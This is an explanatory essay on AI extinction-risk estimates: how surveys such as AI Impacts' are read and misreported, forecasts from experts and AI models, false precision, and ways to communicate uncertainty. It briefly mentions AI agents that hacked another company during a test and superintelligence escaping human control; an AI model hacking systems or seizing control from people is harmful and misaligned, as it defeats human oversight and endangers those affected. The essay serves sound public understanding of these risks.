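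A reporter could also find a trend in either direction, depending on which figures they chose. The mean answer to this question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, which seems to suggest that researchers had become less worried. But the median didn't change, and the mean answer to the first question in the table rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Journalists and even researchers make mistakes with these summaries. IFLScience called the 5% median a "mean". It also repeated the paper's statement that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave "greater than 10%". The paper's chart labels the same figures "10% or higher", which must be right because the highest of the three medians was exactly 10%, so no more than half of any group can have answered above 10%.

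### The fourth survey

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, twice as high as in 2023, but the mean was 18.3%, only about two percentage points higher than before. A headline such as "AI researchers' fears double in a year" would exaggerate this small shift.

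When AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The writer Richard Hanania reports the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. It is therefore accurate to report either that half of the researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster or that a quarter put it at 1% or less.

If the 25th percentile is 1%, about three-quarters of the researchers gave a probability of 1% or more, which is a very high chance for an event that could kill everyone. Hanania is therefore too pessimistic when he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which would leave an outsider with no consensus to trust. One of his readers commented that estimates of 2% and 17% would call for much the same policy. But if Grace is right about what some people mean by 1%, fewer than three-quarters may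 really believe that the chance is that high.

The answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the events of summer 2026. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts uses to find respondents. Employees of these companies might be less worried than academics, or more worried, as Hubinger is.

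### Objections to the surveys

The most common objection is the low response rate, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts replies that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%, and that a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. These comparisons show that the response rates are normal, but people who didn't respond might still have answered differently.

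Grace's survey has stronger evidence about who chose to reply. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers can't have dominated the results. AI Impacts also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher medians for extinction, so their lower response rate may have made the survey slightly understate concern. Women were also less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

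Non-response could change the result substantially. If the 90% who didn't reply in 2024 were only half as likely as those who did to put the risk at 10% or higher, the share among all the researchers would be about 28% instead of 51%. It would then be wrong to say that half of AI researchers put the risk that high, but still true that many of them are worried.

Critics quoted by Scientific American object that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse, and that attention to such scenarios distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They also point to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that considers AI one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that half of the participants had to rate everyday dangers, such as false information and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.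 She also says that she has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying participants $50 each to reduce bias.

Her reply about the wording is only partly convincing. AI Impacts tries several versions of its questions, but they all name extinction and ask for a percentage. Portfolio mentions a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud this year. But a journalist who has seen only the AI Impacts figures might wrongly assume that extinction is AI researchers' main concern.

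Some critics suspect that people who write "5%" mean something far smaller, like the college graduates whose estimates fell a millionfold when the format changed to "1 in X". Grace points out that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI also give slightly higher numbers than the others, and she would expect much lower ones if 5% were a careless way of writing "almost never". This is reasonable evidence, but AI Impacts hasn't tested that format on AI researchers.

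Grace also admits that the answers change with the wording and that it isn't clear how much of the 5% or 10% refers to literal extinction. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, and some participants wrote comments about other outcomes, so "extinction risk" is a misleading label for it.

It is safer to call the participants in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* "AI researchers" than "experts on AI risk". In an online forum discussion of the survey, one commenter doubted that so many people could all be experts. Another replied that they were experts in machine learning, but that few had thought at length about its long-term effects.

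### Other groups, other questions

Other surveys have produced figures from below 1% to above 30%, but much of the difference comes from the questions. The table includes the most useful ones for comparison:

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
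| Superforecasters, Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts, same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| Four AI models, Forecasting Research Institute | September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
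| Experts, MIT Delphi study | Late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, from one type of risk | Five years | Mean 21.5% |

The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk. The 21.5% is for the type they rated most dangerous, AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, and assumes that companies and governments add no new safeguards.

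The Forecasting Research Institute's survey defined a catastrophe as requiring the deaths of about 830 million people. The Delphi study's death threshold was more than 800 times lower, and $100 billion in losses was enough even if nobody died. This difference explains much of the gap between the Delphi study's 21.5% in five years and the survey panel's 0.3% by 2030, though the studies also asked different people and used different averages.

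NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* compared two estimates but overlooked that they were for different outcomes. It gave Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans, remarked that not all estimates were so alarming, and then reported the Delphi study's result as a 10% chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That figure was also a misreading, because the experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 separate types of risk, including 21.5% to dangerous capabilities. The chance that at least one of them leads to such a catastrophe must therefore be at least 21.5%.

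Specialists make similar mistakes. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that was only the experts' figure, about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says that Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he specified neither extinction nor a time period. The paper's next sentence compares his figure with the panel's 0.3% by 2030, so some readers will conclude that Amodei is about 80 times as worried as other experts.

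The results also depend on who takes part. Leaders in AI safety at a 2026 summit gave much higher estimates, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. They may know the arguments better than most AI researchers, but many of them chose this work because they already thought AI was dangerous. Conversely, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

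Some experts refuse to give a number, and a median leaves them out. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to make an estimate. Reporters should say how many experts declined to give a number, since their view is an expert opinion too.

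### Asking AI models

The four AI models in the table are forecasters in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the forecasting project that Tetlock is part of. For AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute asks leading models for the probability of various disasters, publishes the median, and updates it as events unfold. On September 10, 2026, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months and 6% by the end of 2050. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%.

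The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. For AI models, as for human forecasters, doing well on such a test is only weak evidence that their forecasts of catastrophe are accurate.

Agreement between language models may also be misleading. Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models had probably learned from many of the same texts, including reports of expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or other experts. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Someone who asks several chatbots and gets "about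 10%" each time may be getting answers based on the same human sources.

### One sentence and one chart

A good one-sentence report gives the middle answer and the spread, and says what the question asked. For the fourth AI Impacts survey, it could be:

"In December 2024, the typical AI researcher in a large survey saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, but a quarter said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more."

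If there is room for only a headline, "AI researchers split on risk of catastrophe, from under 1% to over 25%" is better than any single percentage. A second sentence should give the response rate and, for a small survey, the margin of error. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of 103 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

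A chart should show the individual answers where possible. This one shows the ten invented answers, with one dot for each expert:

| Probability of catastrophe | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0% | ● |
| Above 0%, up to 1% | ●● |
| Above 1%, up to 5% | ●●● |
| Above 5%, up to 10% | ● |
| Above 10%, up to 50% | ●● |
| Above 50% | ● |

The answer of zero has its own row, so nobody has to decide what the expert who gave it meant. But the rows cover unequal ranges, and the labels have to make this clear.

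Many charts show only the mean and a bar for its margin of error, which readers can easily mistake for the spread of opinion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the bars around the extinction estimates show the standard error, which measures how precisely the survey estimates the mean. For the general question, the bar extends about 0.6 percentage points on either side of 16.2%, although individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The Delphi study's 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, also describes uncertainty about the panel's mean rather than how much the experts disagreed.

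Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman tested this kind of confusion in 2020 with charts of how well an imaginary product worked. People who saw bars for the uncertainty of the average overestimated the product's benefit compared with people who saw bars for the range of individual results, and were willing to pay more for it. By the same logic, readers who see a narrow bar around 16% may think that most AI researchers gave answers close to 16%.

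Kauk's chart avoids this problem. For each group, a box covers the middle half of the answers, lines extend to cover the middle 90%, and a separate mark shows the mean. The scale is logarithmic, so the distance from 1% to 10% is the same as from 10% to 100%, which spreads out the low estimates. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so Kauk puts everything from 0% to 0.1% at the bottom edge.

A logarithmic scale works for scientists, but a newspaper should probably avoid it. In 2020 Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths and asked a basic question about it. About 84% answered correctly when the graph had an ordinary scale, compared with 41% when the scale was logarithmic. The experiment tested a graph of deaths over time, not a chart of expert opinion about AI, so anyone who publishes such a chart should first ask a few readers what they think it means.

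## Precise-seeming numbers and the speaker's credibility

How precise a number looks affects how people judge the person who gives it. If one researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 11.3%, many listeners will assume that the second calculated her figure. She may have, but if she guessed, the figure has false precision, meaning that it looks more exact than her knowledge justifies.

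### Extra digits

In 2014 the psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested how people judge speakers who use precise numbers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each person had been. They thought someone who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people guessed prices with the help of suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested prices such as $63 to those who had suggested $60.

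The players responded to signs of confidence rather than proof of knowledge. In *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the Association for Psychological Science warns that charlatans could exploit this.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the effect by the ordinary rules of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives only as much detail as she has grounds for, so they infer that someone who says a trip takes 49 minutes has timed it. In the pair's earlier experiments, the extra detail stopped influencing people once they had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. A very exact p(doom) might therefore impress listeners who already trust the speaker but not those who suspect a marketing stunt.

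Trusting precise numbers is often sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information beyond their stated confidence. But people who estimate a distance have usually seen a map, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI extinction. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments in which the impression a precise number made also depended on the setting, so results from a price game may not apply to a television interview about AI extinction.

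### "99.99%", "10 to 20%" and "more than 10%"

The best-known p(doom) figures differ in form as well as size:

| Figure | What a listener may infer | What the speaker has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% (Yampolskiy, as Axios gives it) | He has calculated it to a hundredth of a percentage point | Humanity's chance of escape is 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 1,000 |
| 10–20% (Hinton) | He has made a rough judgement | 5% is too low and 50% too high |
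| More than 10% (Hubinger) | He is surer of the minimum than of any exact figure | 5% is too low |

A 99.99% chance of extinction is very hard to defend. Suppose a researcher has an argument that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, but sees a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake. If the argument is wrong, she would put the chance of extinction at 50%. Her overall probability is then 99.5% (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5). To get to 99.99%, she would have to put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 5,000, which is a lot of confidence in an argument about a technology that nobody has built. The same calculation applies to anyone who puts the risk below 0.01% because of an argument that AI is harmless.

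Hinton's range looks suitably rough, but a listener couldn't guess from it that his own view was above 50% before he allowed for other people's opinions. Listeners may conclude from Hubinger's "more than 10%" that his estimate is only a little above 10%, because they may assume that someone who believed 60% would have said "more than half". Hubinger doesn't say in his post whether that conclusion is right.

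A speaker can also give a precise number and tell people not to rely on it. In a 2023 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a talk in which Katja Grace put the overall probability of doom at 19%, then told the audience not to listen to that very much because she might change it tomorrow. Marcus praises her honesty. Grace got the 19% from a long calculation, but the audience would have learned as much from "about 20%", which looks less like a measurement.

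### When a confident speaker is wrong

People tend to believe confident speakers, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) confirmed it in three experiments. Pairs of people tried to identify a target, such as a face, and only one partner had strong information about it. That partner was typically the first to suggest an answer, which may have persuaded the other. In such cases, following the more confident person works well.

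Judging speakers by their confidence works badly when their confidence doesn't match their knowledge, and people adjust once they notice. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, using two witnesses to a car accident. The Psychologist reports that participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but favored the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In later research, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people rely on confidence when they have nothing better to go on, but stop once they can see how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy.

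The witnesses were wrong about something other than the accident. This matters for AI researchers because people can check a researcher's claims about next year's models or jobs, though not her forecast of extinction. If she is equally sure about those claims and gets them wrong, listeners may discount her extinction forecast as well. Precise claims add to this risk because, as Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews, "it's easier to be wrong, the more specific you are".

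### Uncertain advice

A speaker might exaggerate her confidence because she thinks people dislike uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether they do in 11 studies with 4,806 people, who forecast an uncertain event after getting advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

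Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people are more or less likely to follow a forecast that comes with a range. Their 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. For example, some read only that two football teams would probably score 45 points in total, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the forecast with a range.

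A p(doom) of 10% is already uncertain advice, since the speaker admits that she doesn't know whether the catastrophe will happen. These results suggest that she can keep people's respect without claiming near-certainty, and that people may respond better to "I'd put it at about 10%" than to "I'm not sure, maybe 10%". But Gaertig and Simmons took their ranges from real data, and sports fans know that scores vary. A researcher who talks about extinction has no such data, and some of her listeners will know that.

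### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

Some critics think that even a round number is too precise for the risk of human extinction from AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in 2024 and reissued their essay in October 2026, when p(doom) was in the news. They object to using such numbers in public policy. They argue that a government owes people and companies a reason when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's number doesn't qualify. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

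Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right, and they argue that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it counts, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

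The second way is to deduce the probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can give the exact chance of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they know how often small ones hit and how size relates to frequency. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power would match a human brain, but these estimates rest on shaky assumptions and don't address loss of control.

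That leaves subjective judgement, on which forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Participants in both groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found mostly speculation, for example that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

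Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If both forecast events ranging from near-impossible to near-certain, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better on a common scoring rule.

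That number depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If all 1,000 questions were about events with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the second forecaster would expect about ten to happen and only about one would, so the exaggeration would soon be obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about AI, because nobody can assemble a thousand comparable questions about AI catastrophe.

They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, since they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the restriction.

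Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about how the numbers are used. They think experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", and policymakers turn these back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They would prefer experts to state their fears plainly and without numbers, as in the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, although Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with that statement.

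Their account of where p(doom) figures come from is largely convincing, and Hinton admits much the same about his own figure. Their claim that numbers give guesses undeserved authority is plausible but less well supported. They say people have a strong bias towards quantified estimates, but cite no experiment. Jerez-Fernandez and her colleagues compared precise numbers with round ones, not numbers with words, and didn't ask about extinction.

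Being unable to estimate a risk doesn't mean that it is small and, as Marcus points out, doesn't protect anyone from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their more modest proposal avoids this problem by asking governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

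### Swapping numbers

Harford wonders whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or to avoid them. He notes that people make forecasts for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. For example, the early economic forecaster Roger Babson used ideas from Newton that didn't work especially well, but made his name by advertising his successes.

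Marcus has reason to call stating one's p(doom) a ritual, since he once attended a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to say your name and your p(doom). A Talking Points Memo article is harsher and describes such estimates as "bullshitting and spitballing". The article is a commentator's opinion and gives no evidence about how researchers arrive at their figures.

Nobody in this argument has tested whether people discuss AI better with or without numbers. One example in favor of asking for them is the 1951 exchange about "serious possibility", which was useful because Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. When people share their numbers as an icebreaker, they can move on without any such follow-up question.

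### The case for numbers

Vague words can do serious damage. In 1961 America's military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought people would take the phrase to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favorable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

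Numbers also let people see how much they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to the gap between 12% and 0.25% only because the forecasters gave percentages. People can challenge a number by asking why it isn't half as large. In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus says that probabilities show over time who predicts AI progress well.

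The best evidence that precision is worth having comes from Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, who analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament about world politics. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave percentages for events such as a North Korean nuclear test. The researchers then rounded the forecasts as if people had used only a few words. With three levels, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. This is how much worse the average score became:

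| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| The seven levels of ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their errors were small to begin with. For forecasters as a whole, rounding to seven well-chosen levels lost very little accuracy, and the 1.9% loss could be due to chance. So the study is strong evidence against sorting risks into only "likely" and "unlikely", but much weaker evidence that most people need a hundred percentages. Even the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels, each about nine percentage points wide.

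### From world politics to extinction

The tournament does weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Its organizers did not try to choose questions that suited statistical models, yet rounding people's subjective percentages still lost information. A probability can therefore be useful even when the forecaster can't derive it from a formula.

The value of precise percentages is much less clear for forecasts of AI extinction. People in the study by Friedman and colleagues made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, whereas Hubinger's forecast covers ten years. The results were also mixed for low probabilities, where many p(doom) figures lie. When the researchers replaced every forecast below about 15% with roughly 7%, superforecasters did much worse. Forecasters as a whole did slightly worse on average by the Brier score but slightly better by another common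 measure. An ordinary forecaster's 2% may therefore mean little more than "low".

Friedman and colleagues could measure how much accuracy rounding loses only because they knew the outcomes of the events being forecast. Nobody can do the same for extinction, so nobody can show that "12%" is more accurate than "about 10%". Tournament participants who had an hour of training in probability could also make finer distinctions between probabilities. Similar training might help AI researchers too, but nobody could check its effect on their extinction forecasts.

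*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more eager to gather information. But people who had to produce the numbers became more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating. If the same is true of AI risk, a p(doom) figure might make a minister more careful, but producing it might make the researcher overconfident.

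How precise a p(doom) needs to be depends on the decision. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, suggests first working out which probabilities would change what people do. If a government would adopt the same policy for any risk between 10% and 90%, it doesn't need to know whether the risk is 19% or 20%. It only needs to know whether the risk is within that range, and an estimate of "more than 10%" rules out a risk below the range but not one above it.

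## What to say when no single probability can be defended

Hinton gives a probability of human extinction while admitting that nobody knows how to estimate it. A researcher who shares his doubts may prefer not to give a figure, but reporters will still ask her how worried people should be. If she only says "I don't know", some listeners will take it to mean "probably fine" and others "probably doomed". Her other options depend on exactly what she doesn't know.

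### Five levels of uncertainty

In *Don't know, can't know* (2011), the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the social scientist Hauke Riesch divide uncertainty into five levels. The first three arise within a model, which is a simplified description of how something works that people can use for calculations. The other two come from the model's shortcomings, whether or not its makers know about them. The jar of 100 balls can illustrate all five:

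| Level | With the jar | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | Ten balls are red, but nobody knows which ball will come out | Whether catastrophe happens, if everyone agreed on its probability |
| 2. Parameter (a quantity in the model) | Nobody has counted the red balls | How fast AI will improve, if everyone agreed on what drives the improvement |
| 3. Model | The person drawing may pick blindly or may prefer red | Whether to compare AI with past technologies or with a more capable species |
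| 4. Known shortcomings | The jar has a second compartment that nobody has looked into | How a system far more capable than people would behave |
| 5. Unknown shortcomings | Something comes out that isn't a ball | Dangers or safeguards that nobody has thought of |

A roulette player faces only the first level of uncertainty. The astronomers who tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 mainly faced the second, because they agreed on the equations but had imprecise measurements. AI catastrophe involves all five levels, and the last two matter most. Some smaller harms are easier to forecast. Next year's cybercrime losses, for example, should bear some relation to those in earlier years.

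Shortcomings in a model can make a careful calculation badly wrong. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives an example from nuclear power. For years, regulators' models predicted that a given reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, the actual rate is more than one per 4,000 years of reactor operation, at least 250 times the predicted rate. The Fukushima meltdowns were all caused by one tsunami, but counting them as a single accident would only halve the rate.

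*Scientists need the guts to say I don't know* describes a box of double-yolked eggs that supposedly had a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring. The calculation overlooked that packers can detect such eggs and put them in the same box. One supermarket sold a box labeled "double-yolked eggs" for £2.49.

Someone can still combine all five levels into one subjective probability, and would have to do so to place a bet. But Spiegelhalter and Riesch argue that every such figure depends on assumptions that may be inadequate, and that experts should tell policymakers this.

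### Unknown odds and conflicting experts

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but nobody knows how many of each. Most people choose the first urn, whether they can win $100 by drawing a red ball or by drawing a black one.

No probability can justify both choices. Someone who chooses the first urn when red wins seems to think the chance of red in the second urn is below 50%. If she also chooses the first urn when black wins, she seems to think the chance of black in the second is below 50% too. But the two chances must add up to 100%. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones.

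People's aversion to unknown odds, called ambiguity aversion, is less consistent when they stand to lose something, but it is common when the loss is unlikely. In the insurance experiment, for example, people who were given a vague probability of loss and were willing to pay offered more than those who knew the odds. So an AI researcher who replaces "10%" with "nobody knows" won't necessarily make people less worried.

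Disagreement between experts may bother people more than vagueness. If two researchers both say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 20%, their estimates are vague but agree. If one says 1% and the other says 20%, listeners know about as much as before, but the experts now conflict. In three studies, *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people generally prefer vague sources that agree over conflicting ones, which they consider less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people doubt whether the experts are trustworthy and forces listeners to disagree with at least one expert.

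People's preferences were less clear when the outcome was bad, as it would be with AI catastrophe. They split almost evenly between vague and conflicting sources, but preferred conflicting ones if the bad outcome was very likely, perhaps because they could hope the more optimistic expert was right. They still considered conflicting sources less credible.

This dislike of conflict may also depend on having a vague range as the alternative. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports an experiment with money in which participants overwhelmingly avoided gambles with conflicting odds if they could have the same gamble with a vague range. When the alternative was a smaller but certain sum, they treated conflict and vagueness alike. Newspaper readers usually see only the experts' conflicting figures, so they may react less strongly than Smithson's participants.

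Experts can seem to disagree even when their best estimates match. Smithson's *Conflict and Ambiguity*, a study of 395 adults, found that people see conflict between two ranges with the same midpoint if one is wider. Two researchers who say "8% to 12%" and "5% to 15%" might therefore do better to agree on one range before they speak to a reporter.

### Ranges and bounds

A researcher who can't defend a single figure could say, "I think the chance of extinction by 2100 is somewhere between 1% and 30%." This shows how unsure she is, but listeners may think she has ruled out 0.5% and 40%. The Bank of England has a similar problem when it forecasts economic growth, and it draws the forecast as a widening fan. According to LSE's *Trying to quantify uncertainty* (2010), the Bank expects growth to fall inside the fan on 90 out of 100 occasions and outside it on the other ten. The AI researcher can't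 give a success rate like this, but she can add that she wouldn't be very surprised if the right figure were outside her range.

People can also choose the part of a range that suits them. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) cites research in which people tended to interpret ranges about climate change and gun control in line with their existing views. Given a range of 1% to 30% for an AI catastrophe, people may remember only the number that fits how worried they already were.

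A speaker who gives a lower bound, such as "I can't get the chance below 1%", has to defend only one end of a range. Suppose she thinks AI would wipe out humanity if three things happened: someone builds a superintelligence, its goals conflict with human survival, and nobody manages to stop it. If she can't honestly put any of them below 25%, given that the earlier ones have happened, her estimate for all three must be at least about 1.6% (0.25³ ≈ 0.016). A critic can then say which of the three she should have put lower, and why.

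People may mistake a lower bound for an estimate, as headline writers did when they dropped "more than" from Hubinger's 10%. A lower bound also doesn't show how much higher the chance could be. "At least 1%, and possibly far more" is better than "at least 1%" alone, though a hurried reporter may still shorten it to "1%".

### Likelihood and confidence

A speaker could also borrow the IPCC's separate scale for confidence in a finding, which has five levels from "very low" to "very high". The IPCC rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rates agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when robust evidence goes with high agreement, and lowest when limited evidence goes with low agreement. The IPCC uses judgement for the combinations in between.

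On the IPCC's scales for evidence and agreement, the claim that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods as facts would rate as having robust evidence and high agreement, while the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control would rate as having limited evidence and low agreement. A researcher who followed the IPCC's approach might therefore say, "I think the chance of extinction this century is about 10%, but I have very low confidence in that figure."

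If an AI researcher puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 10% but says she has low confidence in that estimate, many listeners would probably conclude that she doubts AI will cause extinction, or that the true chance is below 10%. But low confidence is just as much a reason to think the estimate could be too low. *Don't know, can't know* discusses criticisms of the IPCC's attempt to separate likelihood from confidence, and draws on a scale that medical researchers use to rate the quality of evidence. The original version of that scale rated evidence by how likely further research was to change an estimate. The AI researcher could similarly say, "My guess is 10%, but new research could easily change it to 1% or 40%."

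*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence. Most published p(doom) figures express only direct uncertainty.

### Warnings without a probability

A speaker can also leave out the probability and say what people know, what they don't know, and what they are doing to find out. For example:

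"We know that AI agents hacked another company during a test in July. We don't know whether much more capable systems would try to take control from people, or whether anyone could stop them. Researchers test each new model for signs of this, but they don't yet have a test that could show a superintelligence was safe."

Each sentence is easy to defend, and listeners learn from the last two what kind of news would matter. But they still can't tell whether the speaker thinks catastrophe is a remote possibility or more likely than not, because two researchers with p(doom)s of 0.1% and 60% could both sign this statement.

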